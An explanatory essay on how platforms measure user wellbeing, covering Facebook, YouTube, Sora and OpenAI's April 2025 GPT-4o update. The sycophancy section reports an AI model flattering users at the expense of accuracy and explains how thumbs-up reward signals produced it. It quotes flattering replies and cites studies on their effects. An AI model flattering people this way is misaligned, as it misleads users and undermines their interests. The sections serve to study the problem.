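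People demand substantial payment to leave Facebook, which is odd because leaving slightly improves their mood. One explanation is that the payment partly reflects how much they want to use Facebook rather than how much they like it. In the 2018 trial, people who had spent four weeks away from Facebook valued it less and used it less afterwards. If the payment people demanded measured a steady benefit, a month away should not have lowered it. The drop fits this explanation, but others are possible. People may have expected leaving to be worse than it was, or Facebook may have become less useful to them once they had lost track of their friends' conversations.

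Another difficulty for the wanting account is that self-control problems can make the payment people demand too low as well as too high. People name their price in advance, when they aren't scrolling, and someone who knows she has a self-control problem might accept less money because she wants the help. In the phone experiment, 24% of participants said they valued the bonus more highly for this reason.

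The payment may also cover benefits that a question about mood doesn't measure. A mother who sees photographs of her grandson and a man who learns from a local group that the school is closing have both gained something, even if neither would report being happier that month. The 2018 trial found one such benefit, since people who left knew less about the news. A desire theorist would count being informed as a benefit for people who wanted it, and most objective-list theorists would count it regardless. On this explanation both measurements are right, but the mood scale measures only part of what the payment covers.

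Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered a different explanation in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). A student may use TikTok mainly because other students do, and would be left out if she alone stopped. The researchers asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave each platform for four weeks while the others stayed. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. If everyone left together, the students would have paid an average of $28 to have TikTok gone and $10 to have Instagram gone.

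Suppose a student would be $59 worse off if she left TikTok alone, but $28 better off if everyone left. She stays because she can only decide for herself. The others stay for the same reason, although on average they would prefer that nobody used it. Students could therefore use TikTok, and ask to be paid to leave it, even if they wished it did not exist, so neither shows that TikTok benefits them.

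These students had never experienced a campus without TikTok, so they may have been wrong about how much they would like it. They may also have been wrong about what leaving alone would be like. Participants in the deactivation trials did leave while their friends stayed, and on average their mood improved slightly. Either being left out harms people in ways that hardly affect their mood, or they overestimate the harm beforehand. People valued Facebook less after their month away, which makes some overestimation likely.

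If the trap is real, individual trials understate what people would gain by leaving together. A study of whole colleges hints at this. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when Facebook first reached American colleges in 2004 and 2005, somewhat more than individual users gained by leaving in 2020. But early Facebook had no news feed and the students were a much narrower group, which may explain the whole difference.

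All three explanations probably apply to some users. If any one of them does, a company can't treat the payment people ask for as proof of how much good social media does them.

### How far the results can be trusted

The most obvious weakness is self-selection. Meta, which owns both platforms, showed the Facebook invitation to 10.6 million people, and only about 0.2% were in the main analysis. People who would not leave Facebook for $25 a week could not take part. They may be the people who benefit most from it, but they may also include those most compulsively attached to it, so the direction of the bias is uncertain.

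Participants also knew what they were being paid to do, and might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Paying the control group to leave for a week reduced this problem, since everyone had some experience of quitting, but may not have removed it, because someone who has given up Instagram for six weeks has more reason to say that it was worthwhile. The effects are so small that about 4 people in 100 improving their answer by one step would be enough to produce the whole result. Allcott and colleagues think such effects are probably limited, but say they cannot rule them out.

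Results from smaller trials vary widely. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimates ranged from 0.02 standard deviations, in a trial of 151 people by Mosquera and colleagues, to 0.47, in a trial of 140 by Lambert and colleagues. The 0.02 estimate was indistinguishable from zero, but a simple comparison within a group of 151 has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way, which is too wide to detect or rule out an effect of 0.06. The average across the seven, weighted towards the more precise trials, was 0.11. The effects in the much larger 2020 trials were about half that or less, which is a good reason to distrust striking results from small samples.

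The election may have mattered too. Participants in the control groups felt worse around election day than before or after it, and leaving either platform offset more than half of that drop. But people more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more from leaving, which is some evidence against political posts being the main problem.

Nobody in these trials stayed away for longer than six weeks. Over a year, people might find better uses for their time, or they might lose touch with friends and regret leaving. The trials also don't cover the feeds people use now, because they ran in 2018 and 2020, before short videos spread to most of the large platforms. Allcott and colleagues say such changes may have altered the kind and amount of overuse. A platform could find out by offering its current users the same bonus and limits.

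## YouTube, Facebook and Sora: replacing time spent with other targets

Some companies that run these services have also come to distrust time spent as a target. YouTube now tries to predict how viewers will rate their satisfaction. In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that get people talking to each other. OpenAI launched a video app called Sora in September 2025 and promised that most users would feel it had made their lives better.

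### From clicks to watch time

When YouTube started on its recommendation system in 2008, everyone saw much the same "Trending" page of popular videos, and not many people watched them. The YouTube blog post *On YouTube's recommendation system* describes how the company then began recommending videos to each person, at first by counting clicks. In the post's example, a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on a promising thumbnail, but the video is of someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next video she tries is similar. She clicks many times before she finds the highlights, so a system that counts clicks gets a higher score than if it had shown her the highlights first.

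In 2012 YouTube added watch time, which detects this problem because she leaves the bedroom videos within seconds. Views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube accepted the loss, which suggests it took the change seriously, but the fall doesn't show that viewers were better off, because a system that favours longer videos would also produce fewer views.

Watch time has its own weakness, because it can include time that viewers later regret. The post gives a first-person example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving at cooking. YouTube says it doesn't want viewers to regret the time they spend, so it began asking them whether they did.

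### How a few survey answers score every video

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent on the video as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Since most viewings never receive a rating, the company has to guess the rest:

1. It collects the ratings that viewers do give, along with other information, such as how long they watched and whether they liked or shared the video.
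2. A model learns to predict the ratings from this information.
3. The model predicts how every other viewer would have answered, and the system uses these predictions alongside clicks, watch time and other signals when it ranks videos.
4. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training and checks the predictions against them.

Each of these steps can introduce errors, starting with the small number of answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a video service that lets viewers answer only "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Fewer than 2% respond. Their answers correlate with their behaviour, so a model can learn from only a few of them, but for the same reason it may mostly be relearning the old engagement metrics. If people tend to watch a certain kind of video to the end and then regret it, the model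 will overrate those videos unless enough viewers have said so.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 people receive a survey after a video. 2,000 are fans of the channel, of whom 90% liked the video and 5% answer. The other 8,000 are casual viewers, of whom 40% liked it and 0.5% answer. The company gets 100 answers from fans, 90 of them satisfied, and 40 from casual viewers, 16 of them satisfied. In total, 106 of the 140 answers, or 76%, are satisfied, although only half of the 10,000 viewers liked the video.

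*USM* (2024) describes a remedy called inverse propensity weighting. A second model predicts how likely each person is to answer, and the company gives more weight to answers from people who rarely answer. In the example, each fan's answer counts 20 times and each casual viewer's 200 times, which brings the estimate back to 50%. But a single casual viewer's answer can now move the estimate by 2 percentage points. The weights also can't correct for people who don't answer *because* they disliked the video, if nothing else distinguishes them from casual viewers who enjoyed it.

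Regressional Goodhart adds another error, because the top-ranked videos will tend to be overrated. YouTube can detect some of this error using the survey answers it keeps back, especially if it checks the top-ranked videos separately. But those answers all come from people who answer surveys, so they can't show how well the model predicts the satisfaction of people who never do.

### What a good rating leaves out

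Valued watchtime is still measured in minutes, so longer videos have an advantage. Suppose a ten-minute recipe video has a 90% chance of earning four or five stars, and a padded thirty-minute version has a 50% chance. The short version would average 9 valued minutes per viewer and the padded one 15. If YouTube ranked by this measure alone, it would recommend the padded version, though half its viewers would rate it three stars or lower. YouTube says it uses no set formula, so outsiders can't tell how much this matters in practice.

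Ratings of single videos, like ratings of single tweets in the Twitter audit, also can't show when a session went on too long. A question about the whole session would be better, and YouTube does ask some questions of this kind. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) shows one from 2023, which asked people whether they had seen too many clickbait videos or spoilers on their homepage that day. Asking whether they had watched for too long would get closer to the problem.

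The same review found that several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term user retention. This supports the hopeful view that companies can profit by satisfying people. But other surveys did not correlate with retention, depending on their wording and on how the platform defined retention, and the reviewers knew of no clear public evidence on the point. A company that tries twenty survey questions and keeps the one that best predicts return visits may also end up with another engagement metric, worded as a question about satisfaction.

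YouTube doesn't treat satisfaction as sufficient. It points out in its post that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and that it doesn't want to recommend such a video. Human evaluators therefore judge samples of videos for accuracy and harm, and a model extends their judgements to the rest. YouTube's approach to news and science is closer to an objective-list theory than to hedonism, but it lets viewers judge music and entertainment for themselves.

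YouTube reports that when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with placing no limits on them. The effect is small and the figure is YouTube's own, but it suggests that some of what attracts clicks puts people off the service.

It is harder to tell how much weight YouTube gives the survey answers. Tubefilter (2021) quotes YouTube's Cristos Goodrow as saying that satisfaction is the most important thing for the recommendation system "after responsibility". According to Search Engine Journal, click-through rate and watch time were still important in 2025, and YouTube used surveys alongside them. The Mozilla Foundation, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers, argues that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of wellbeing. Only YouTube has the survey answers and ranking weights that would settle this, but outsiders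 could still ask a panel of viewers about the videos recommended to them, as Milli and colleagues did with tweets.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook's News Feed is the personalised list of posts that people see when they open the site. Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed at the time, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that its ranking would favour posts that spark "conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that interacting with others was better for people's wellbeing than passively watching videos, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site.

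The company had another reason, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and that Facebook feared people might eventually stop using it. The two motives are compatible. An employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

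Facebook called the new measure meaningful social interactions, or MSI. It gave its staff a little over a month to decide how many points each kind of interaction should earn. According to Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used results from experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments to predict how much more people would post. So the weights partly reflected what people found meaningful and partly what would keep them posting.

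| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or a reshare without text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to CNN, 30 according to the Wall Street Journal |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units, so "You are an absolute idiot" counted but "Congratulations!" did not. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were, multiplying them by 0.3 for complete strangers, for example. In the surveys, people had cared more about who they interacted with than about the type of interaction.

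An example with invented probabilities shows how such weights can mislead. Say a woman has a 30% chance of liking a photo of a friend's baby and a 2% chance of writing a significant comment on it. The photo's expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 0.9. A post that insults her political party has a 5% chance of a like from her, a 10% chance of an angry emoji and a 6% chance of a significant comment, so its score is 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.06 × 30 = 2.35. If she would be arguing with strangers, this is multiplied by 0.3 and falls to about 0.7, below the photo's score. If her cousin reshares the insult and she would be arguing with him, the post may keep its full score and appear well above the photo.

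Targeting comments is an example of causal Goodhart. Comments may be a good sign that friends are enjoying each other's company, but Facebook could also get more of them by starting arguments. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told CNN that the company's surveys seemed quite limited, because the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

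### What Facebook's researchers found

Some of the results were good. According to one internal memo, posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and people found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

The change in time spent is less clear. Hagey and Horwitz write that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while Metz cites a 2019 note saying that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be true, since people might have read the feed for longer while watching fewer videos elsewhere on the site, but the reports don't show whether they did.

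Facebook repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. This is probably the most relevant evidence about the change, because the change was meant to make people's time more valuable. But we can't tell how large the decline was, or how much of it the new ranking caused, without knowing how many users said this and what people with the old ranking would have said.

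Publishers and politicians also adapted to the change, an example of adversarial Goodhart. Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform". He pointed to a post listing things that white people are guilty of saying, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while articles on animals and self-care struggled. A political party in Poland estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Both had an interest in blaming Facebook, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen. But Facebook's own analysis found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments were more negative, and found the same for other popular publishers.

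Facebook's researchers traced much of the trouble to reshares. The formula boosted posts predicted to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook removed this boost for political and health posts, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. The team then asked to extend the change. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was willing to test the extension but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then, Facebook was protecting MSI for its own sake, even where its researchers had found that it promoted the wrong posts.

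### Five points for anger

Facebook's "angry" emoji shows how hard it was to tell what a reaction meant. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 an "angry" reaction counted five times as much as a like. Zuckerberg had publicly suggested using it to show dislike, but the algorithm showed people who did so more of the same. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook had cut the weight to 4 in 2018, and later reduced it to 1.5 and then, in September 2020, to 0.

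The Cato Institute objects that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the ranking. At five points each, the 11 billion "love" clicks a week made 55 billion points, and the 429 million "angry" clicks made about 2 billion. But the angry reactions clustered on posts that Facebook itself considered harmful, so they could still matter a great deal for those posts even if they hardly mattered on average.

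When Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users' activity did not change, so in this case the company could have improved the feed years earlier with no apparent downside.

Merrill and Oremus also describe a problem like the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook could halve the score of a post it considered harmful, but a billion-point post would still have 500 million points and stay at the top of people's feeds. It's hard to believe any post was worth millions of times as much to a reader as the average one, so most of such a score was probably error. Capping scores would have helped more here than a better estimate of what a comment is worth.

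### Facebook's defence

In response to these reports, Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering at Facebook, told the Journal that any optimisation "gets exploited or taken advantage of" in some ways, and that the company had a team working to limit this. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that political divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Clegg (2021), then in charge of the company's global affairs, accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotes in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* and denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposed fixes have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, so rejecting one doesn't mean ignoring the research behind it.

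Clegg's point is fair in general, but it doesn't address the weights. Stone's is also reasonable, though a ranking can make politics nastier without having caused the division.

Zuckerberg replied after Frances Haugen, the former employee who had disclosed the documents, testified to Congress. ABC News' *Zuckerberg breaks silence, denies Facebook whistleblower's claims* (2021) quotes him as saying that Facebook made the change knowing that people would spend less time there, because research suggested it was better for their wellbeing. He also said that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry posts. These are good reasons to doubt that Facebook set out to make people angry. But while Facebook may have been sincere about its new target, the memos suggest that it was slow to correct it partly because the corrections threatened other metrics it cared about.

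Facebook's researchers were well placed to check the results, and they did. The public learned what they had found only because Haugen disclosed it.

### Demoting posts that are "bad for the world"

Facebook also tried using survey answers more directly. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook then trained a model to predict the answers, as YouTube had, and showed posts lower in people's feeds if they had a high predicted chance of being rated bad.

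In the first experiment, people saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in its summary that the results were good except for the drop in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In the second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved this version. A spokesman said that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

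Facebook may not have knowingly chosen the worse feed for its users. In the divided-user model, people open an app only when they expect the session to be worth it, so if they opened Facebook less, they may have been getting less out of it. Someone can enjoy reading a rumour about a politician and still say that the rumour is bad for the world. But people also open apps out of habit or because of notifications, and a drop in those visits might have done them good. The newspaper did not report how large the drop was.

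To find out which explanation was right, Facebook could have asked people in both groups whether they were satisfied with the feed and what they did with the time when they stayed away. Session counts don't measure either. In the angry emoji case, by contrast, removing a bad signal left activity unchanged. Serving users better may reduce engagement in some cases and not in others, so a company has to test each change.

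### What OpenAI promised with Sora

Sora let people make short AI videos, put themselves and their friends in them, and scroll through other people's videos. When it launched, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora 2* that it was easy to imagine everyone "being sucked into an RL-optimized slop feed". RL is reinforcement learning, which here would be used to hold people's attention. Altman made an unusually specific promise. OpenAI would make significant changes unless most users felt, after six months, that their lives were better than if they had never used Sora, and it would close the service if it couldn't fix the problem.

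This is a better standard than time spent or a star rating, because it compares a person's life with Sora to their life without it. But users would have to imagine the past six months without Sora. People can be wrong about this, as some may have been when they asked for payment to leave Facebook. Since OpenAI was admitting users gradually anyway, it could have given access to people chosen at random and compared them with others still waiting for an invitation.

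The answer would also depend on who counts as a user. Suppose 100 people join and 50 quit within six months. If 35 of those who stay and 10 of those who quit think Sora has improved their lives, the app passes among current users (70%) but fails among everyone who tried it (45%). The promise would also hold if 60 people were slightly better off and 40 were much worse off, even though Sora would have done a good deal of harm.

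In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), OpenAI said the app would periodically ask people about their wellbeing and offer to adjust their feed. By default, the feed would favour videos from people they knew and videos likely to inspire their own. OpenAI said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed" and had designed the app to get people to create videos more than watch them. Its only current plan for making money, it said, was to eventually let people pay to make extra videos when demand was high. That plan gave OpenAI less reason to keep people scrolling than a company that sells advertising has, although it would still benefit if people made more videos than they really wanted to.

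Users could also tell the feed in plain language what they wanted. Altman suggested that people might ask for something relaxing or energising, or for videos only for a certain amount of time. This is attractive for anyone who finds it hard to stop, because an instruction she gives at seven in the evening still applies at midnight. The company also learns what she wanted before she started watching, which it can't learn from clicks. Altman added that if people truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them do that too. He didn't want to be paternalistic, which is reasonable, but OpenAI would still need to work out whether a request like this at one in the morning reflects what she wants as well as her earlier instruction did.

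### What the Sora feed used

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (3 February 2026) lists signals that the ranking might use, including a person's posts, likes, comments and remixes, the accounts they follow, their ChatGPT history unless they turn this off, and the city they are in. For each video, the feed might consider views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less content like it, and its maker's follower count. OpenAI used these signals to predict what people might like to see and "riff off of".

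The list doesn't include answers to the wellbeing polls, though it gives examples and may not be complete. If the feed never optimises for those answers, they remain a more reliable check on whether it is doing people good. But in that case, the feed's targets look fairly conventional apart from the emphasis on remixes.

A remix is some evidence that a video inspired somebody. Causal Goodhart could affect this proxy too, because the easiest way to get more remixes may be to favour jokes that anyone can quickly copy by inserting their own face. People would then make more videos without getting more satisfaction from making them. OpenAI could have checked for this by asking people how they felt about videos they had made a month earlier. Outsiders could have surveyed users, but only OpenAI had the poll answers and could compare them with what each person had seen.

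### Why Sora's closure doesn't settle the question

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, and did so on 26 April. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that Sora was using a lot of computing power and that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and computers on fewer things. Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) quotes the farewell message, which told users that what they had made "mattered" but did not say whether Sora had improved their lives.

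OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from the wellbeing polls. The promise would also have been hard to test, because Sora opened to the public on 30 September 2025 and OpenAI announced its closure six days before the first public users could reach the six months Altman had named.

Altman made himself use TikTok while OpenAI was developing Sora, got "addicted", and deleted the app after a three-hour session one Saturday, according to *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026). His experience illustrates how strong the pull can be, even for someone studying it. The article's summary says that OpenAI shut Sora because it used too much computing power, although the headline makes the stronger claim that OpenAI shut it for the same reason Altman deleted TikTok.

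Barrington and Farid (2026), in *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale*, think that users got bored and will "eventually vote with their feet" against feeds like Sora's. They also cite an estimate that generating the videos cost $15 million a day. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports that downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February. This fits a loss of interest, but downloads mostly count new users, and a fall after a burst of publicity is weak evidence of whether the people who stayed enjoyed the app.

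Even if most users did leave, they might have left because Sora wasn't worth their time, or because other apps were better at keeping them. A feed that avoids hooking people will probably lose some of them to feeds that do hook them, so OpenAI could have kept its word and still lost users.

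## The GPT-4o update that test users preferred

When OpenAI launched Sora, it already had reason to doubt that users' approval was a reliable guide. Five months earlier, in April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users who tried the new version before its release preferred it, but it praised people so lavishly that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

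### How thumbs-up ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several weighted reward signals. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that adding the signal, along with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

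An example with invented numbers shows how a useful signal can do this. A woman asks ChatGPT what it thinks of her first short story. It could misread the plot and give her detailed advice about a scene she didn't write, tell her honestly that the ending doesn't work, or tell her the story is brilliant. Each answer's total score is (1 − w) × primary reward + w × thumbs reward, where w is the weight on the thumbs reward.

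| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total, w = 0 | Total, w = 0.2 | Total, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the plot | 8.2 | 1 | **8.2** | 6.8 | 5.3 |
| Honest about the ending | 8 | 5 | 8.0 | **7.4** | 6.8 |
| Calls it brilliant | 6 | 9 | 6.0 | 6.6 | **7.2** |

When the weight on thumbs, w, is zero, the misreading wins narrowly because the primary reward scores it too high. A weight of 0.2 corrects for this, and the honest answer wins. At 0.4 the flattery wins, even though the primary reward still ranks it last. The honest answer wins only when w is between about 0.05 and 0.33.

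OpenAI says that several changes looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. Suppose two teams each add a signal, with a weight of 0.2, that happens to score these answers the same way as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each team tests its own change and finds an improvement. When OpenAI combines the changes, the two signals have a total weight of 0.4, which is enough to give the flattering answer the highest score.

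### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI ran a broad set of standard tests on the new version's maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used ChatGPT suggested that they liked the update.

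The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on the same kind of user judgment as the training. If people give flattery more thumbs-up ratings, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more, and will then earn more of them in the test. The test could show that the training had worked, but not that those judgments were a poor guide.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off, although according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company weighed a few people's impressions against good test results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

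OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told the New York Times

OpenAI's employees have since supplied some details that its accounts leave out. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously. Four employees said that OpenAI had tried several candidate versions on users, who preferred the answers of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

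A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said it had objected that HH felt off because it too readily prolonged conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem but never formally recorded it as a reason to stop the launch.

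Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that OpenAI had begun tracking usage in early 2023, which was controversial among staff at the time. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI watches whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

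HH fits Wong's reasoning in one respect, since its users liked the answers more and came back more. So the gap between wanting and liking doesn't explain this failure. Adding a satisfaction metric to an engagement metric, as YouTube did, wouldn't have revealed the problem, because HH scored higher on both.

Once HH was public, OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". A likely reason test users reacted differently is that they saw only the praise for their own ideas, while people on social media could see that everyone was getting it. But vocal users may not be typical, and neither OpenAI nor the newspaper reports that most users disliked HH.

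The rollback did not end the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But Altman posted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than earlier versions at maths, science and coding.

The newspaper also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died. Most of these cases can't be due to HH, which lasted only a few days, and a collection of cases can't show how often a flattering chatbot causes a crisis. After a study linked heavy use with worse outcomes, OpenAI's safety researchers had proposed reminding users to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small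 and poorly designed, and that the company set the idea aside for months.

### Experiments on why people reward flattery

Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would do less harm if people gave flattering responses lower ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to flattery from AI in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

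In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. In the live experiment, people spent eight rounds talking with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The researchers told the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

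Afterwards, participants answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the answers were with the flattering reply.

| | Imagined dispute, style varied | Imagined dispute, supposed author varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
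| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour. Willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the live chats. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who got the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the flattering one.

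One possible reason is that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and considered their point of view less often. People also had trouble noticing the flattery. They described the flattering and disapproving chatbots as objective or fair about equally often. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The AI answered that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

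Someone who gives an answer like this a thumbs-up may think she has received an impartial opinion, so her rating doesn't show that she wanted flattery. In the same research, 11 AI models sided with the writer in 51% of the forum disputes where the community had decided against the writer. If she knew that, she might rate the same reassurance much lower. Her informed preference, which is what matters in Railton's theory, could therefore differ from her rating even if she thought carefully before giving it.

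The main weakness of the experiments is that they had no neutral reply. The live chats compared a flattering chatbot with one told to disapprove regardless of what the user had done. People may have rated the flattering one higher because they disliked being scolded, rather than because they liked flattery. Cheng and colleagues had a fair reason for leaving out a neutral version, which is that people often took neutral replies as approval, but without one we don't know how flattery would compare with a tactful, honest answer. Some people in the live chats may also have had nothing to apologise for, so their reluctance to apologise was not necessarily a mistake.

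Meng (2026), in *Social Calibration of Sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, agrees that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on user preferences, but raises questions about method. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on what people use the AI for, since a person might want a neutral judge one day and an editor another. They compared the AI with strangers who had no stake in the dispute, and they leave open whether close friends would have agreed with the user more or less often.

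Cheng and colleagues wrote some of the replies in a warm, informal style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the conflict, but whether the reply took their side did. A company could therefore reduce sycophancy while keeping its chatbot warm, and making the chatbot cold would probably not reduce the harm.

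### The protest at GPT-4o's retirement

Many people valued GPT-4o for its warmth. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days after they protested. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026) reports that more than 20,000 people signed a petition to keep it. HH had been gone for nine months, so they weren't defending that version, but other versions of GPT-4o had also been criticised for flattery.

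Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o, three other models from ChatGPT in February* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Estimates of how many people this was range from 100,000 to 800,000, depending on the figure used for ChatGPT's total users. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could use it, because most users without a paid plan had no access to it after August.

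The most detailed study of the users' reasons covers the August protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts on X. About 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks. One user called it "my partner in my creative business" and said losing it without notice was a blow. About 27% expressed personal attachment. One had named their companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others said it had comforted them when they were depressed. Many objected to losing the choice itself. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

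People gave similar reasons in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, quotes a user who wrote that every model can say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told him that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users could grieve as they would for a friend.

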